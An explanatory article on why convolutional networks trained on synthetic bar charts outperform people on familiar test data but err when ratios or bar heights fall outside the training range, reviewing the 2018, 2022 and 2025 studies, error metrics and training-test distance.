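# Why convolutional networks trained on synthetic images can beat people on familiar test data and fail on data sampled differently

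## What is the task, and what does it mean to sample the test differently?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters across an image and combines their outputs layer by layer. CNNs are best known for naming the objects in photographs, but they can also output a number, such as how many cells a microscope image contains or how tall one bar of a chart is relative to another. Researchers often train these networks on synthetic data, which are images that a program generates from chosen settings. The program also computes the right answer for each image, so every answer is exact and the supply of examples is nearly unlimited.

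Researchers have used bar charts to test what CNNs learn from synthetic images. *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CNNs estimate the ratio of two bars more accurately than people when the test charts resemble the training charts, but can do worse than people when the charts differ. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (Jiang, Chao and colleagues, 2025) reports that CNNs' errors increase when the test values fall outside the range used in training. Both results depend on how the researchers chose the test charts.

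### The bar-chart task

The task is older than the networks. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, wanted to know which kinds of chart people read most accurately. They showed 55 people a series of bar charts in which dots marked two bars, or two segments of bars, and asked what percentage the smaller was of the larger. The charts came in five types:

- Type 1 is a grouped bar chart, with two clusters of bars on a common baseline. The dots mark two neighbouring bars in the left cluster.
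- Type 2 is a divided (stacked) bar chart, with two columns cut into segments. The dots mark the bottom segment of each column.
- Type 3 is a grouped chart again, but the dots mark one bar in each cluster, so other bars stand between them.
- Type 4 is a divided chart in which the dots mark the top segment of each column. These segments start at different heights.
- Type 5 is a divided chart in which the dots mark two segments of the same column, one on top of the other.

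In types 1 to 3 a reader can compare the positions of the two bar tops along one scale. Types 4 and 5 force a comparison of lengths, because the marked segments have no common starting line. Cleveland and McGill assigned the numbers after the analysis, from the type people read best to the type they read worst. Each person judged ten pairs of values in all five types. The instructions asked for "a quick visual judgment" and ruled out measuring with a pencil or a finger. (The analysis covers 51 people, since four had clearly not followed the instructions.)

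The heights came from a list of ten values between 10 and 56.2, each about 21% larger than the one before, so any two neighbours on the list have the same ratio. The correct answer is about 83% for bars of 10 and 12.1 and also for bars of 46.4 and 56.2, although the second pair is more than four times as tall.

### How a network learns it

Haehn, Tompkin and Pfister (2018), in *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with CNNs*, turned the experiment into a training problem. Their program picks the bar heights, computes the ratio, draws a black-and-white chart of 100 by 100 pixels and marks the two target bars with a single pixel each. It then adds slight random noise to every pixel, to make it harder for a network to succeed by memorising individual images. The network takes the pixels as input and estimates the ratio as a number from 0 to 1. For bars 19 and 45 pixels high, the right output is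 0.42.

Training adjusts the network's internal weights, which include the filters, until its outputs come close to the true ratios. The computer runs a small batch of charts through the network (32 at a time in this experiment) and calculates the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (estimated ratio − true ratio)²

It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this figure, and moves on to the next batch. Haehn and colleagues used 60,000 charts for training. They stopped training once the error on another 20,000, the validation set, had failed to improve for ten passes through the training data. The last 20,000 formed the test set, which played no part in training. Cui and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues kept the same numbers.

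Because the errors are squared, an error of 0.10 adds a hundred times as much to the total as an error of 0.01, so large errors have the most influence on training. Only errors on training charts count toward the total, so the finished network's output for any other chart is a by-product of the weights that suited the training charts.

### What a held-out test measures

Researchers usually test a trained network on examples held back from training. This assumes that every training and test example is drawn independently from the same probability distribution ("i.i.d."). According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), both sets must share the same data-generating mechanism and the same sampling mechanism. In practice, researchers meet this requirement by splitting one pool of data at random.

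*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer-drawn image as x = g(y), where y is the list of settings (sizes, positions, colours), g is the drawing program and x is the image. A probability distribution p(y) gives how often each combination of settings occurs. An in-distribution test uses the same g and p(y) as training. An out-of-distribution test draws its settings from a different p(y), producing values or appearances that were absent or rare in training.

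As long as the assumption holds, a test score works like an opinion poll. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats the error on the test set as an estimate of the error in the whole population, and calculates that about 2,500 test cases are enough to estimate a classifier's error rate to within one percentage point (one standard deviation). Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many cases. By this standard, 20,000 charts are plenty. But a poll of Norwegians estimates opinion in Norway, and polling more of them does not make it an estimate for Sweden. Schott and colleagues note that a shift between training and test data violates the i.i.d. assumption, so the guarantees of statistical learning theory do not directly apply.

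The gap matters because quite different rules can earn the same score. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout and dropped to random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere. It had learned where the shapes were, and the held-out test could not show this, since location and shape predicted the label equally well there. (This was a fully connected network; the authors note that the design of a convolutional one would have ruled out this particular shortcut.)

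Suppose the taller marked bar were 45 pixels high in every bar chart used for training. A network could then reach zero error by dividing the shorter bar's height by 45, without using the taller bar. It would be just as accurate on held-out charts from the same program. But on a chart with marked bars 16 and 38 pixels high, it would give 36% when the true ratio is 42%.

With photographs, it is often hard to say whether a test is in-distribution. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports that its new test set for a well-known collection of small photographs could only imitate the original distribution, because that distribution had no precise definition. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting shifts in tables of data, defines "in-distribution" by how a batch was drawn, because density usually fades gradually, with no natural line between inside and outside.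 Synthetic charts avoid much of this trouble because the program that draws them defines the distribution. If it draws bar heights only between 10 and 93 pixels, a bar of 5 pixels has probability zero.

A test chart can be new to a network without being out-of-distribution. Jiang and colleagues sorted the possible ratios into 94 bins, each one percentage point wide. In their baseline condition, they used simple random sampling to pick 28 bins for training and 19 others for the test. No test bin occurred in training, but they still call the condition i.i.d. because they drew both sets the same way and the test bins lie scattered among the training bins.

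### Ways for a test to differ

A range shift changes which values occur in the test, either of the measured quantity or of the bar heights that determine it. Cui and colleagues trained networks on charts whose bars encoded values from 10 to 93, then tested them on charts with values from 1 to 9 and from 94 to 100. A test chart could have the same colours and title as a training chart, but with one marked bar so short that it barely rises above the axis.

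An appearance shift changes how the image looks but not the right answer. For example, if a chart has marked bars of 19 and 45 pixels, making every bar's outline one pixel thicker leaves their ratio at 42%. Cui and colleagues changed the title, the background, the bars' colour, width and outlines, and the position of the marking dots. Jiang and colleagues instead held colours, line widths and gaps constant, so that any change in error had to come from the values.

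In a range shift, it also matters whether the ratios or only the heights are new, because different pairs of heights can give almost the same ratio. Bars of 19 and 45 pixels give 0.422, and bars of 16 and 38 give 0.421. Jiang and colleagues put both pairs in the same bin, and their program could draw either one when it needed a ratio of 0.42. Their setup allows 3,240 pairs of heights but has only 94 bins. If training contained only the first pair and the test contains the second, the ratio is familiar but the heights are new. This is hardly a change for a person who judges proportions, but it gives the network a different arrangement of pixels, and the weights that produce 0.42 for one arrangement may not produce it for the other.

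A test can also use familiar heights in new ratios. Suppose training contains both pairs, and the test combines the 16-pixel bar with the 45-pixel one, or the 19-pixel bar with the 38-pixel one. The ratios are then 0.36 and 0.50. Schott and colleagues call this kind of test "composition", meaning that each value occurred in training but the combination did not.

Interpolation means predicting for values between those seen in training, and extrapolation means predicting for values beyond them. If the ratio of the shorter bar to the taller one is 0.10, 0.20 and so on up to 0.60 in the training charts, a test chart with a ratio of 0.35 calls for interpolation and one with a ratio of 0.80 calls for extrapolation. Schott and colleagues test interpolation by removing values from training at regular intervals, and extrapolation by removing all training values above a threshold.

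Interpolation and extrapolation apply to one quantity at a time. A chart with bars 5 and 12 pixels tall has a height ratio of 0.42, well inside the imagined training range. But if no training bar was shorter than 10 pixels, the same chart requires extrapolation in height.

### Measuring the error

Two measures of error are common in this literature, and the same network can look quite different depending on which is used. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between the estimate and the true value. On the ratio scale from 0 to 1, an MAE of 0.05 means that the estimates are off by five percentage points on average. Jiang and colleagues used MAE in their tests of range shift because every trial counts in proportion to its error, and because someone using a chart-reading network may be unable to tell which answers to discard.

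Cleveland and McGill used a measure that later authors call the midmean log absolute error (MLAE). For each judgment it takes

log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8)

and then averages over the middle half of the judgments, leaving out the best quarter and the worst quarter. They chose a logarithm to measure relative error, added the 1/8 because some errors were very close to zero, and trimmed because a few answers were wildly off. In the original study the trimming ran over the 51 people who had judged the same chart. The formula that Cui and colleagues give trims over a set of estimates in the same way.

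Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is −3, the base-2 logarithm of 1/8. A score of s corresponds to an error of 2^s − 0.125 percentage points.

| MLAE | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| −2.76 | about 0.02 |
| 1.4 | about 2.5 |
| 3.51 | about 11 |
| 4.0 | about 16 |
| 4.7 | about 26 |

The last row corresponds to guessing. Haehn and colleagues report a score of 4.7 for random answers on this task, and a network that output 50% for every chart would score about 4.6 if the true percentages were spread evenly between 0 and 100. We would therefore expect outputs unrelated to the image to score in this region. An increase of one unit of MLAE means the error roughly doubles, except near the bottom of the scale, where the added 1/8 matters.

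These figures are typical errors, not averages, because averaging logarithms pulls the result towards the smaller errors and trimming removes the largest ones. If eight estimates miss by 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 40 percentage points, the mean absolute error is 6.75 points, while the MLAE is about 1.1, which converts to 2 points. If the worst miss grows from 40 points to 80, the mean absolute error rises to 11.75 points and the MLAE stays the same.

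## How accurate are the networks when test and training images match?

On charts drawn like the training charts, the best networks now typically miss the true ratio by less than a tenth of a percentage point. People typically miss by two or three points on the easiest charts. In the first large comparison, people were more accurate than the networks, and the reversal has not been fully explained.

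### The 2018 failure

Haehn and colleagues trained four kinds of network. The simplest, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has no convolutional filters and feeds every pixel directly into one layer of 256 units. The other three were CNNs: LeNet with 2 convolutional layers, VGG19 with 16 and Xception with 36. VGG19 and Xception were designed to name the objects in photographs. The researchers trained both from random starting weights, and also tried versions that kept the filters from earlier training on photographs.

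They began with nine simpler tasks, in which the network estimates one property of a simple drawing, such as a line's length, an angle's size or a patch's darkness. VGG19 trained from scratch averaged an MLAE of 0.40, a typical error of about 1.2% of the range of possible values. *Evaluating graphical perception capabilities of Vision Transformers* (Poonam, Vázquez and Ropinski, 2025) reports a human average of 3.16 on these tasks, or nearly 9%.

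The networks did much worse on the bar-chart task. The two marked bars took their heights from Cleveland and McGill's list of ten, and the eight other bars had random heights between 10 and 93 pixels. Averaged over all the networks, the MLAE ranged from 3.67 on type 4 to 4.35 on type 3, or typical errors of 12 to 20 percentage points. Random answers score 4.7. On type 1, the easiest for people, the best network was VGG19, which scored 3.51 (about 11 points), while people scored 1.4 (about 2.5 points). Training one network on all five chart types gave an average of 4.36, and using five times as much training data made the result worse.

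Haehn and colleagues concluded that CNNs "cannot complete the task". They argued that a network has to find the right two bars and then relate them, and that there are far more possible charts (about 9 × 10¹⁶) than it can store. People can do it because they have a general concept of length.

A separate experiment in the same paper fits this diagnosis badly. Each chart had five bars whose values added up to 100, a dot marked the tallest, and the network estimated the ratio of each of the other four to it. VGG19, trained from scratch with the same settings, scored 1.15, a typical error of about 2 points. So a CNN trained this way could estimate one bar's height relative to another's, at least in charts with five bars and many different values.

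### The replication

A conference abstract, *Are Machines more Effective than Humans for Graphical Perception Tasks?* (Jiang, Chao and colleagues, 2022), first reported a reversal, with CNNs' errors on the ratio task up to three times lower than people's. Haehn and Pfister, from the original team, co-wrote the abstract and both of the detailed papers that followed in 2025, so they helped overturn their own earlier result.

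Cui and colleagues returned to the ten heights and the black-and-white charts to test eight architectures, including the MLP, LeNet, VGG19 and ResNet152, a 152-layer network in which connections skip over groups of layers. They trained each architecture from scratch with eight combinations of settings.

The most important setting was the optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the error into a change in each weight. Haehn and colleagues had used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. If g is the slope of the error with respect to a weight w, each update is

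v ← μv − ηg, then w ← w + v

where η is the learning rate and μ is the share of the previous step that carries over. (The Nesterov version, which the 2018 experiment used, measures the slope slightly ahead, at the place where the carried-over step would land.) The newer optimiser, AdamW, divides by the recent size of the slopes:

w ← w − η × m/(√s + ε) − ηλw

Here m is a running average of the slope, s is a running average of the squared slope, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the last term shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

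With a squared-error loss, the slope shrinks along with the error. When the misses fall from 10 points to a tenth of a point, the slope and SGD's steps both become roughly a hundred times smaller. AdamW's steps stay about the same size because it divides m by √s, and the two shrink together. This probably explains why AdamW could keep refining a network that was already nearly right.

Cui and colleagues chose the learning rates by running short training sessions on a third of the data and narrowing the range step by step, once starting from large values and once from small ones. For each pair of network and optimiser, the table gives the range of MLAE scores on type 1 charts across four settings, with the typical errors in percentage points.

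| Network | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 1.04 to 1.43 (1.9 to 2.6 points) | −2.41 to −1.71 (0.06 to 0.18 points) |
| ResNet152 | −0.61 to 0.72 (0.5 to 1.5 points) | −2.76 to −2.42 (0.02 to 0.06 points) |

VGG19 performed about as well as people when trained with SGD. With AdamW, both networks were far more accurate than people at every setting, so the advantage does not depend on one favorable choice among the 64 combinations. Even the MLP, which has no convolutional filters, reached 0.35. This surprised the researchers, so they checked the training curves for signs of overfitting and found none.

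### Why did the result change?

Cui and colleagues attribute the reversal to better-chosen settings and, above all, to AdamW. Their own figures show that this explanation is incomplete, because most of the error disappeared without AdamW. VGG19 trained with Nesterov SGD had a typical error of about 11 points in 2018 and about 2 points in the replication.

The learning rate is one possible explanation for the remaining difference. Haehn and colleagues fixed it at 0.0001 for all networks and tasks, while Cui and colleagues searched for good values.

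The difference may also come from how the two teams divided their charts. Haehn and colleagues prevented leakage by keeping the values in their training, validation and test sets distinct. According to the reconstruction in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, the ten heights, rounded to whole pixels, gave 43 different ratios, which the program assigned at random to the three sets. If the ratios were split 60/20/20 like the images, a network trained on about 26 ratios and was tested only on ratios that were not in its training set. Cui and colleagues instead split their images into five equal parts and used each in turn for validation. They describe no separation by ratio, so the same ratios presumably occurred on both sides of each split, which would make the 2018 test harder for a reason unrelated to optimisers.

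The division may also have cut training short. Haehn and colleagues stopped training once the validation error levelled off, and their validation charts contained only unfamiliar ratios, so training could have ended while a network was still improving on the training charts.

*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* offers a different explanation: the networks of 2018 had too few pairs of heights to learn from. Its experiments reused the old optimiser, learning rate (0.0001) and batch size, and also kept the test ratios out of training. The main change was that the marked bars could have any whole-number height from 5 to 85 pixels. VGG19's mean absolute error was 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for people who did the task online.

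This improvement probably came from training on more pairs of heights per ratio, because the number of ratios barely changed. The networks trained on 28 one-point-wide bins of ratios, compared with about 26 ratios in 2018. But each bin contained about 34 pairs of heights on average, so training covered roughly 960 pairs instead of fewer than 30. Halving the number of bins to 14 left the error at 0.011. A network trained on one pair per ratio can fit the training charts through any pixel pattern that happens to go with each answer, but with 34 pairs per ratio it has to use something they have in common, most obviously the ratio itself.

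The main differences between the three experiments are these:

| Experiment | Heights of the marked bars | Optimiser | Test ratios also in training? | VGG19's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haehn and colleagues | 10 values | SGD, rate 0.0001 | No | MLAE 3.51 (about 11 points) |
| Cui and colleagues | 10 values | SGD or AdamW, rates chosen by search | Presumably | MLAE 1.04 (about 2 points) with SGD, −2.41 (about 0.06 points) with AdamW |
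| *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* | All whole numbers from 5 to 85 | SGD, rate 0.0001 | No | 1.1 points on average |

The first two rows give typical errors on type 1 charts. The last row gives an untrimmed average over all five types, so it is not directly comparable with the first two.

Greater variety in the bar heights therefore seems to be enough by itself. It raised VGG19 from near guessing to better than people, even with the old optimiser and unfamiliar test ratios. It is less clear whether a better optimiser is also enough by itself, because Cui and colleagues seem to have changed how the charts were split between training and testing at the same time. Training with AdamW on the ten heights, with the test ratios held out, would settle this, but none of these papers reports that experiment. We expect AdamW would fit the 26 or so training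 ratios more closely, but that might not make the network more accurate on the held-out ratios.

The two explanations mostly account for different parts of the gap, because greater variety can turn a failing network into a good one, while AdamW can bring an already good network close to perfect.

Poonam and colleagues recently repeated the 2018 procedure with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. They kept the old way of generating charts, the separation of values between sets, and SGD at a learning rate of 0.0001. Their best transformer averaged 0.95 on the nine simple tasks and 4.72 on the bar charts, no better than guessing. They changed neither the heights nor the optimiser, so either could explain the failure, but the result suggests that the 2018 procedure is a poor way to teach this task.

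A programming error is another possible explanation. The 2018 paper's code repository, published under the name Rhoana, has a warning about "a potential bug" in the code that trained VGG19 and Xception from scratch. The warning gives no details of the bug or any effect on the results. Such a bug could not explain all the poor results, because a separate script trained the MLP and LeNet, which also did badly. But it could have lowered the VGG19 score that is now the point of comparison.

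### Why a network can be more accurate than a person

A network receives the exact pixels, which contain all the information needed for a perfect answer. In a chart with marked bars of 19 and 45 pixels, the top of each bar lies on one particular row of the image. The random noise that Haehn and colleagues added changes a pixel by at most 2.5% of the difference between black and white, too little to make black and white pixels indistinguishable. Misreading the shorter bar by one pixel would move the answer from 42.2% to 44.4%, a change about as large as a person's typical error on a type 1 chart. A typical error of 0.02 points means the network in effect gets both heights exactly right.

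Another experiment by Haehn and colleagues shows how much exact pixel values can help. They drew 1,000 dots at random places, added up to ten more, and asked how many they had added. People's answers were off by 44% on average, worse than random guessing, because nobody can tell 1,004 dots from 1,007 at a glance. VGG19's were within 3%. A program can solve this task by adding up the dark pixels and subtracting 1,000, and CNN layers are well suited to addition.

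The network also gets far more practice. It goes through its 60,000 labelled charts up to 500 times in the replication, while the people in Cui and colleagues' laboratory study had three practice trials. The network is trained only to output one number, in most of these experiments for only one type of chart, whereas people use the same visual system for other tasks, such as recognising faces and catching balls.

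Finally, a trained network has no perceptual noise. It returns the same number every time it processes the same image, whereas a person's estimate varies from one glance to the next.

Rounding also adds a little to people's error. Someone who saw every chart perfectly but answered in whole percentages would score about −1.4, because rounding alone adds an average error of a quarter of a percentage point. Answers in whole percentages are therefore too coarse to measure differences below that level, such as the one between networks scoring −2.4 and −2.8. Rounding has little effect on the comparison between networks and people, because people's score of +1.4 is far above that limit.

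Haehn and colleagues had already given a similar account of the nine simple tasks. They wrote that a network can easily predict the answer from training examples that differ only slightly from the test image, while a person has to make a precise geometric estimate, which is hard. On this account, the network's advantage depends on having similar training examples.

### Recognising the answer or working it out

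The ten fixed heights allow a much simpler method than estimating a ratio. Ten heights form only 45 pairs, with nine different ratios before rounding and 43 after it. In the replication's first charts, the marked bars also stood in the same place every time. A network could check a few pixels in each of the two columns, identify which of the ten heights each bar had, and output the answer that went with that pair in training. The MLP's score of 0.35 suggests that a method like this is feasible, since an MLP has no built-in way to apply what it learns in one part of the image to another.

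Cui and colleagues therefore widened the task in three steps, training ResNet152 with AdamW afresh each time:

1. They doubled the number of possible heights for the marked bars from 10 to 20, still evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. This gives 190 pairs.
2. They let every bar take a random height between 10 and 93.
3. They let the marks fall on any two adjacent bars out of ten, which gives nine possible places.

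The error rose somewhat as the task grew, but after all three steps the MLAE was still −2.30, a typical error of about 0.08 points.

This rules out memorising whole images, since the eight unmarked bars alone can take more than 10¹⁵ combinations of heights, but it is weaker evidence against memorising pairs of bars. Counted in whole pixels, there are 84 heights between 10 and 93, so two adjacent bars can have 84 × 84 = 7,056 combinations of heights. After the second step, 60,000 training charts would cover each combination about eight times, and hardly any test chart would contain a new one. The third step raises the number to 63,504 combinations of heights and position. If the program chose among them evenly, about four in ten test charts showed a combination that was missing from training.

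The network must have handled many of those charts well. The trimming in the MLAE could exclude bad misses on a quarter of the charts, but even if that quarter consisted entirely of new combinations, the other new ones would need a typical error below about 0.6 points for the overall score to reach −2.30. The network could still be using a stored table of pairs that works at any position, because nearly every pair had occurred somewhere in training, if not in the same place, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere.

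*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* gives better evidence against such a lookup table, because its test ratios were absent from training. The pairs of heights that produce those ratios were therefore absent too, so the network had nothing to look up. A network that always gave the nearest ratio from its 28 training bins would miss by about two points on average, whereas VGG19 missed by 1.1. It must have produced values between the ones it had trained on, which takes some smooth rule, though not necessarily division.

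The networks were also highly accurate on charts that look more like those in a newspaper. Cui and colleagues generated colour charts of 150 by 150 pixels with axes, labels and titles, and drew the bar values from several differently shaped distributions. Separate networks for the five chart types scored between −2.52 and −1.91, or about 0.05 to 0.14 points of typical error. Accuracy differed little between types, even for the stacked charts that people find hard.

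All these colour charts, in both training and test sets, had values between 10 and 93, so the scores don't show whether the networks' rule works for values outside that range.

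## What happens when the values lie outside the range used in training?

A network's error stays low up to the edge of its training range and then climbs steadily. Jiang and colleagues reported in their 2022 abstract that CNNs lost accuracy on test cases outside the span of the training data. The same group's later paper, *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, measures how the error depends on which values the networks trained on.

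### Four ways to choose the training values

The researchers kept the test the same and changed only the training values. They began with the 94 ratio bins, which run from 0.06 to 0.99. They picked 19 bins at random for the test and another 19 for validation, which left 56. From these they chose 28 training bins in four different ways:

- Random: any 28 of the 56, as in the baseline condition.
- Coverage: the lowest and highest available bins first, then the bin farthest from both, which lies near the middle of the scale. Each later choice is the bin farthest from all those already chosen.
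- Far from test: the 28 bins farthest from the test bins. They tend to form clusters, because neighbouring bins lie at similar distances from the test.
- Lowest only: the 28 lowest bins. The 56 bins lie scattered over the whole scale, so this training range ends at a ratio of about 0.5.

The networks trained on ratios far from the test ratios still had training examples from many parts of the scale, whereas those trained on only the lowest ratios had no examples with a ratio such as 0.8.

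A parallel experiment applied the same four sampling methods to the height of the taller marked bar, which could be anything from 6 to 85 pixels. The test used 16 of these 80 heights, validation used another 16, and training used 24 of the remaining 48. Lowest-only sampling therefore limited the taller bar in training charts to about 45 pixels.

The height experiment removed some bar heights from training but kept nearly every ratio, because the shorter bar could still take any lower height down to 5 pixels. For example, bars of 20 and 40 pixels could appear in training, while bars of 40 and 80 pixels, which have the same ratio, appeared only in the test. In the ratio experiment, the lowest-only networks were trained on no ratios much above 0.5. Their training data also lacked some heights for the shorter bar, which must be less than 43 pixels tall for the ratio to be below 0.5.

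The researchers trained VGG19 and ResNet50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet152, on each of the five chart types and repeated every combination five times. Each experiment used 200 networks and tested each one on 20,000 charts, producing 4 million estimates. Both architectures showed the same pattern. VGG19 was more accurate, which the researchers attributed mainly to how they configured the networks. The figures below are for VGG19.

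### How large the errors were

The table gives the mean absolute errors, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Choice of training values | Ratio experiment | Height experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Random | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| Far from test | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| Lowest only | between 0.013 and 0.056 | 0.059 |

The paper plots the average for the lowest-only networks on ratios but doesn't give the number. In its statistical tests, these networks did worse than the far-from-test networks (0.013) and better than people who did the task online (0.056), so the table gives the range between those two values.

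With ratios, only the networks trained on the lowest values did significantly worse than the others. Choosing training values far from the test values made almost no difference, probably because 28 training bins can't all be far from 19 test bins scattered over the same scale. The researchers give a similar explanation, that this training set still had enough distinct values across the scale.

For bar heights, networks trained on values far from the test values did significantly worse than those trained with random or coverage sampling, and networks trained on only the lowest values did worse still. For VGG19, the difference between random and coverage sampling (0.027 against 0.015) was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that very short bars caused much of the difference between the three methods that draw on the whole scale. Coverage sampling always includes the shortest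 available height, which random sampling often misses.

### The knee in the curve

An average over the whole test hides the most informative result, because about half of the test values lay inside the lowest-only training range. The researchers therefore plotted the networks' estimates against the true ratios. Perfect answers would form a diagonal line. The lowest-only networks stayed close to the diagonal throughout the range they had trained on, then bent away from it at the edge, so that the curve looks like a knee. Beyond the edge, the error grew almost linearly with distance. (*Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes errors of this kind to networks extending their last linear piece, or a constant, into regions without data.)

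Inside the training range, which was the lower half of the scale, the networks' average error for ratios was 0.008. This was slightly better than the 0.011 of the networks trained on the whole scale, presumably because the same 28 bins were twice as close together.

For heights, the error was 0.025 inside the range and 0.059 overall. If half of the test heights lay above the range, the average error there was about 0.093, or 9.3 percentage points. This is the more telling of the two failures because the ratios had appeared in training. Tall bars probably had too, because the program gave the unmarked bars random heights. But the networks had never trained on a chart in which one of the two bars to compare was tall.

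For ratios above the training range, the same calculation gives an average error of at most about 10 points. If the networks' estimates had stayed at the highest training ratio, they would have been off by about 24 points. The estimates must therefore have kept rising past that ratio, but at the wrong rate.

Error on a shared validation set, drawn from the full range, determined when training stopped for all four kinds of network. Lowest-only networks never trained on charts with high ratios, but those charts helped determine when their training ended. Someone who had only low ratios could not choose the stopping point this way. Networks that are equally accurate inside the training range can differ outside it, so this stopping rule probably makes the out-of-range results look somewhat better than they would be in practice.

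Training could also have ended too soon if the error on high ratios stopped improving while the network was still getting better at low ones. The in-range error of 0.008 suggests that this did little harm to the networks trained on 28 bins, but it may matter more for networks with fewer training values.

### Fewer training values

Using VGG19 on type 1 charts, the researchers next reduced the number of distinct ratio bins in training from 28 to 14, then to 7 and finally to 3. They do not mention reducing the number of charts, so a network with three bins presumably still trained on 60,000 images.

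| Ratio bins in training | Error with random sampling | Error with coverage sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 14 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.073 |

With three bins, the error was about 13 times as high under random sampling and about 7 times as high under coverage sampling. (An answer of 50% for every chart would give an error of about 0.23 if the test ratios were spread evenly.)

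A short calculation shows why random sampling suffers more. Suppose a program draws n training values and one test value at random from the same scale. The test value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so the chance that it is the smallest or the largest of them is

2/(n + 1)

With 28 training values, about 7% of test values fall outside the training range. The share rises to 13% with 14 training values, 25% with 7, and 50% with 3. A network trained on three random ratios therefore extrapolates on about half of its test, which still counts as in-distribution because the training and test values were drawn the same way. Training on too few distinct values to cover the range can cause large extrapolation errors even when the sampling method stays the same.

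Coverage sampling leaves few test values outside the training range because it picks the two ends of the scale first. With three bins, it trains a network on ratios near 0.06, 0.52 and 0.99, so nearly every test ratio lies between two training ratios. The network's error was lowest near those three ratios and rose between them, but it could not keep growing as it did when the network was trained only on the lowest ratios and tested on higher ones. A network that always gave the nearest of the three ratios would miss by about 12 points on average. VGG19 missed by 7.3, so it must have produced some intermediate values, though they were far from accurate.

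The other two methods did worse. With 7 bins, the far-from-test networks had significantly larger errors than the random and coverage networks, because a small set of far-from-test bins no longer spans the scale. With 3 bins, all four methods differed significantly, and the order from best to worst was coverage, random, far from test, lowest only. In the height experiment, where the smallest training set also had three values, coverage again gave the lowest error, and far-from-test sampling did not differ significantly from lowest-only sampling.

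Removing training values also made the networks' answers less stable. When coverage is poor, a network's answers depend heavily on which few values it was trained on. The researchers correlated the networks' estimates before and after each cut. As long as at least 7 ratio bins remained, the correlation was above 0.99 for both random and coverage sampling. When they included the networks with 3 bins, it fell to 0.72 for random sampling and 0.98 for coverage sampling. In the height experiment, the figures were 0.48 and 0.97.

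The shared stopping rule probably contributed to the errors at the smallest sizes. Networks trained on all the values ran for an average of 67 passes through the data, and those trained on the fewest ran for 29. The researchers take the early stop as a sign that these networks had failed to generalise. But these networks also received less than half as much training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having three values from the effect of stopping early. Training all the networks for the same number of passes would help to settle this.

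Coverage sampling is still useful for preparing training data because it requires no knowledge of the test values and never did worse than random sampling here. Networks trained this way also needed, on average, about 70% less training time to reach a comparable error than networks trained on random samples.

### Training-test distance

The researchers looked for one quantity that would predict the error under all four methods and all sizes of training set. They chose the training-test distance, which is the average distance from each test value to the nearest training value:

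D = (1/n) × Σ (distance from test value i to its nearest training value)

Suppose a network trains on ratios of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the test ratios are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.80.

| Test ratio | Nearest training ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 or 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The training-test distance is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.50)/3 = 0.20, and most of it comes from a single test value. If the network trains on the same number of values, but at 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, the distances are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, and the average falls to 0.10.

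Across 80 training runs (four methods, four training set sizes and five repetitions), the correlation between this distance and the error was 0.98 for ratios and 0.94 for heights. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line.

The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. In one, networks counted between 80 and 159 cells in simulated microscope images, where the cells varied in shape and could partly overlap. In the other, they counted between 20 and 99 nodes in diagrams of dots joined by thin lines. The researchers again split 80 possible answers into test, validation and training values, applied the four sampling methods and reduced the training values in steps. The correlation between distance and error was 0.97 in both tasks. These tasks are still similar to the bar task, since a network estimates one number that rises smoothly along a scale. In both, the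 amount of drawn material also tends to grow with the count, so a network might do well inside the training range without picking out individual cells or nodes.

*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* concludes that CNNs' "biases simply depend on the training-test distance", but "simply" goes too far. The 80 runs cover a wide span of distances. Three lowest-only bins all lie near a ratio of 0.1 or below, more than 0.4 from the average test ratio, while 28 random bins leave an average distance of only about 0.02. Over a span that wide, distance and error can be very highly correlated even if other things also affect the error.

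The sampling rules allow a rough estimate of the distance for each kind of training set. Setting these estimates beside the reported errors suggests that at least two other things matter:

| Ratio bins in training | Estimated distance | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| 28, random | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 28, lowest only | 0.12 | between 0.013 and 0.056 |
| 3, coverage | 0.12 | 0.073 |
| 3, random | 0.14 | 0.146 |

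Training on three random bins gives twice the error of training on three coverage bins, although the random bins are only slightly farther from the test data. This is probably because the distance measure does not distinguish a gap between two training values from an equal gap beyond the last one. In the toy example, 0.15 and 0.35 both count as 0.05 away, although 0.15 lies between two training ratios and 0.35 lies beyond all of them. Training answers constrain the network's estimate from both sides at 0.15 but from only one side at 0.35.

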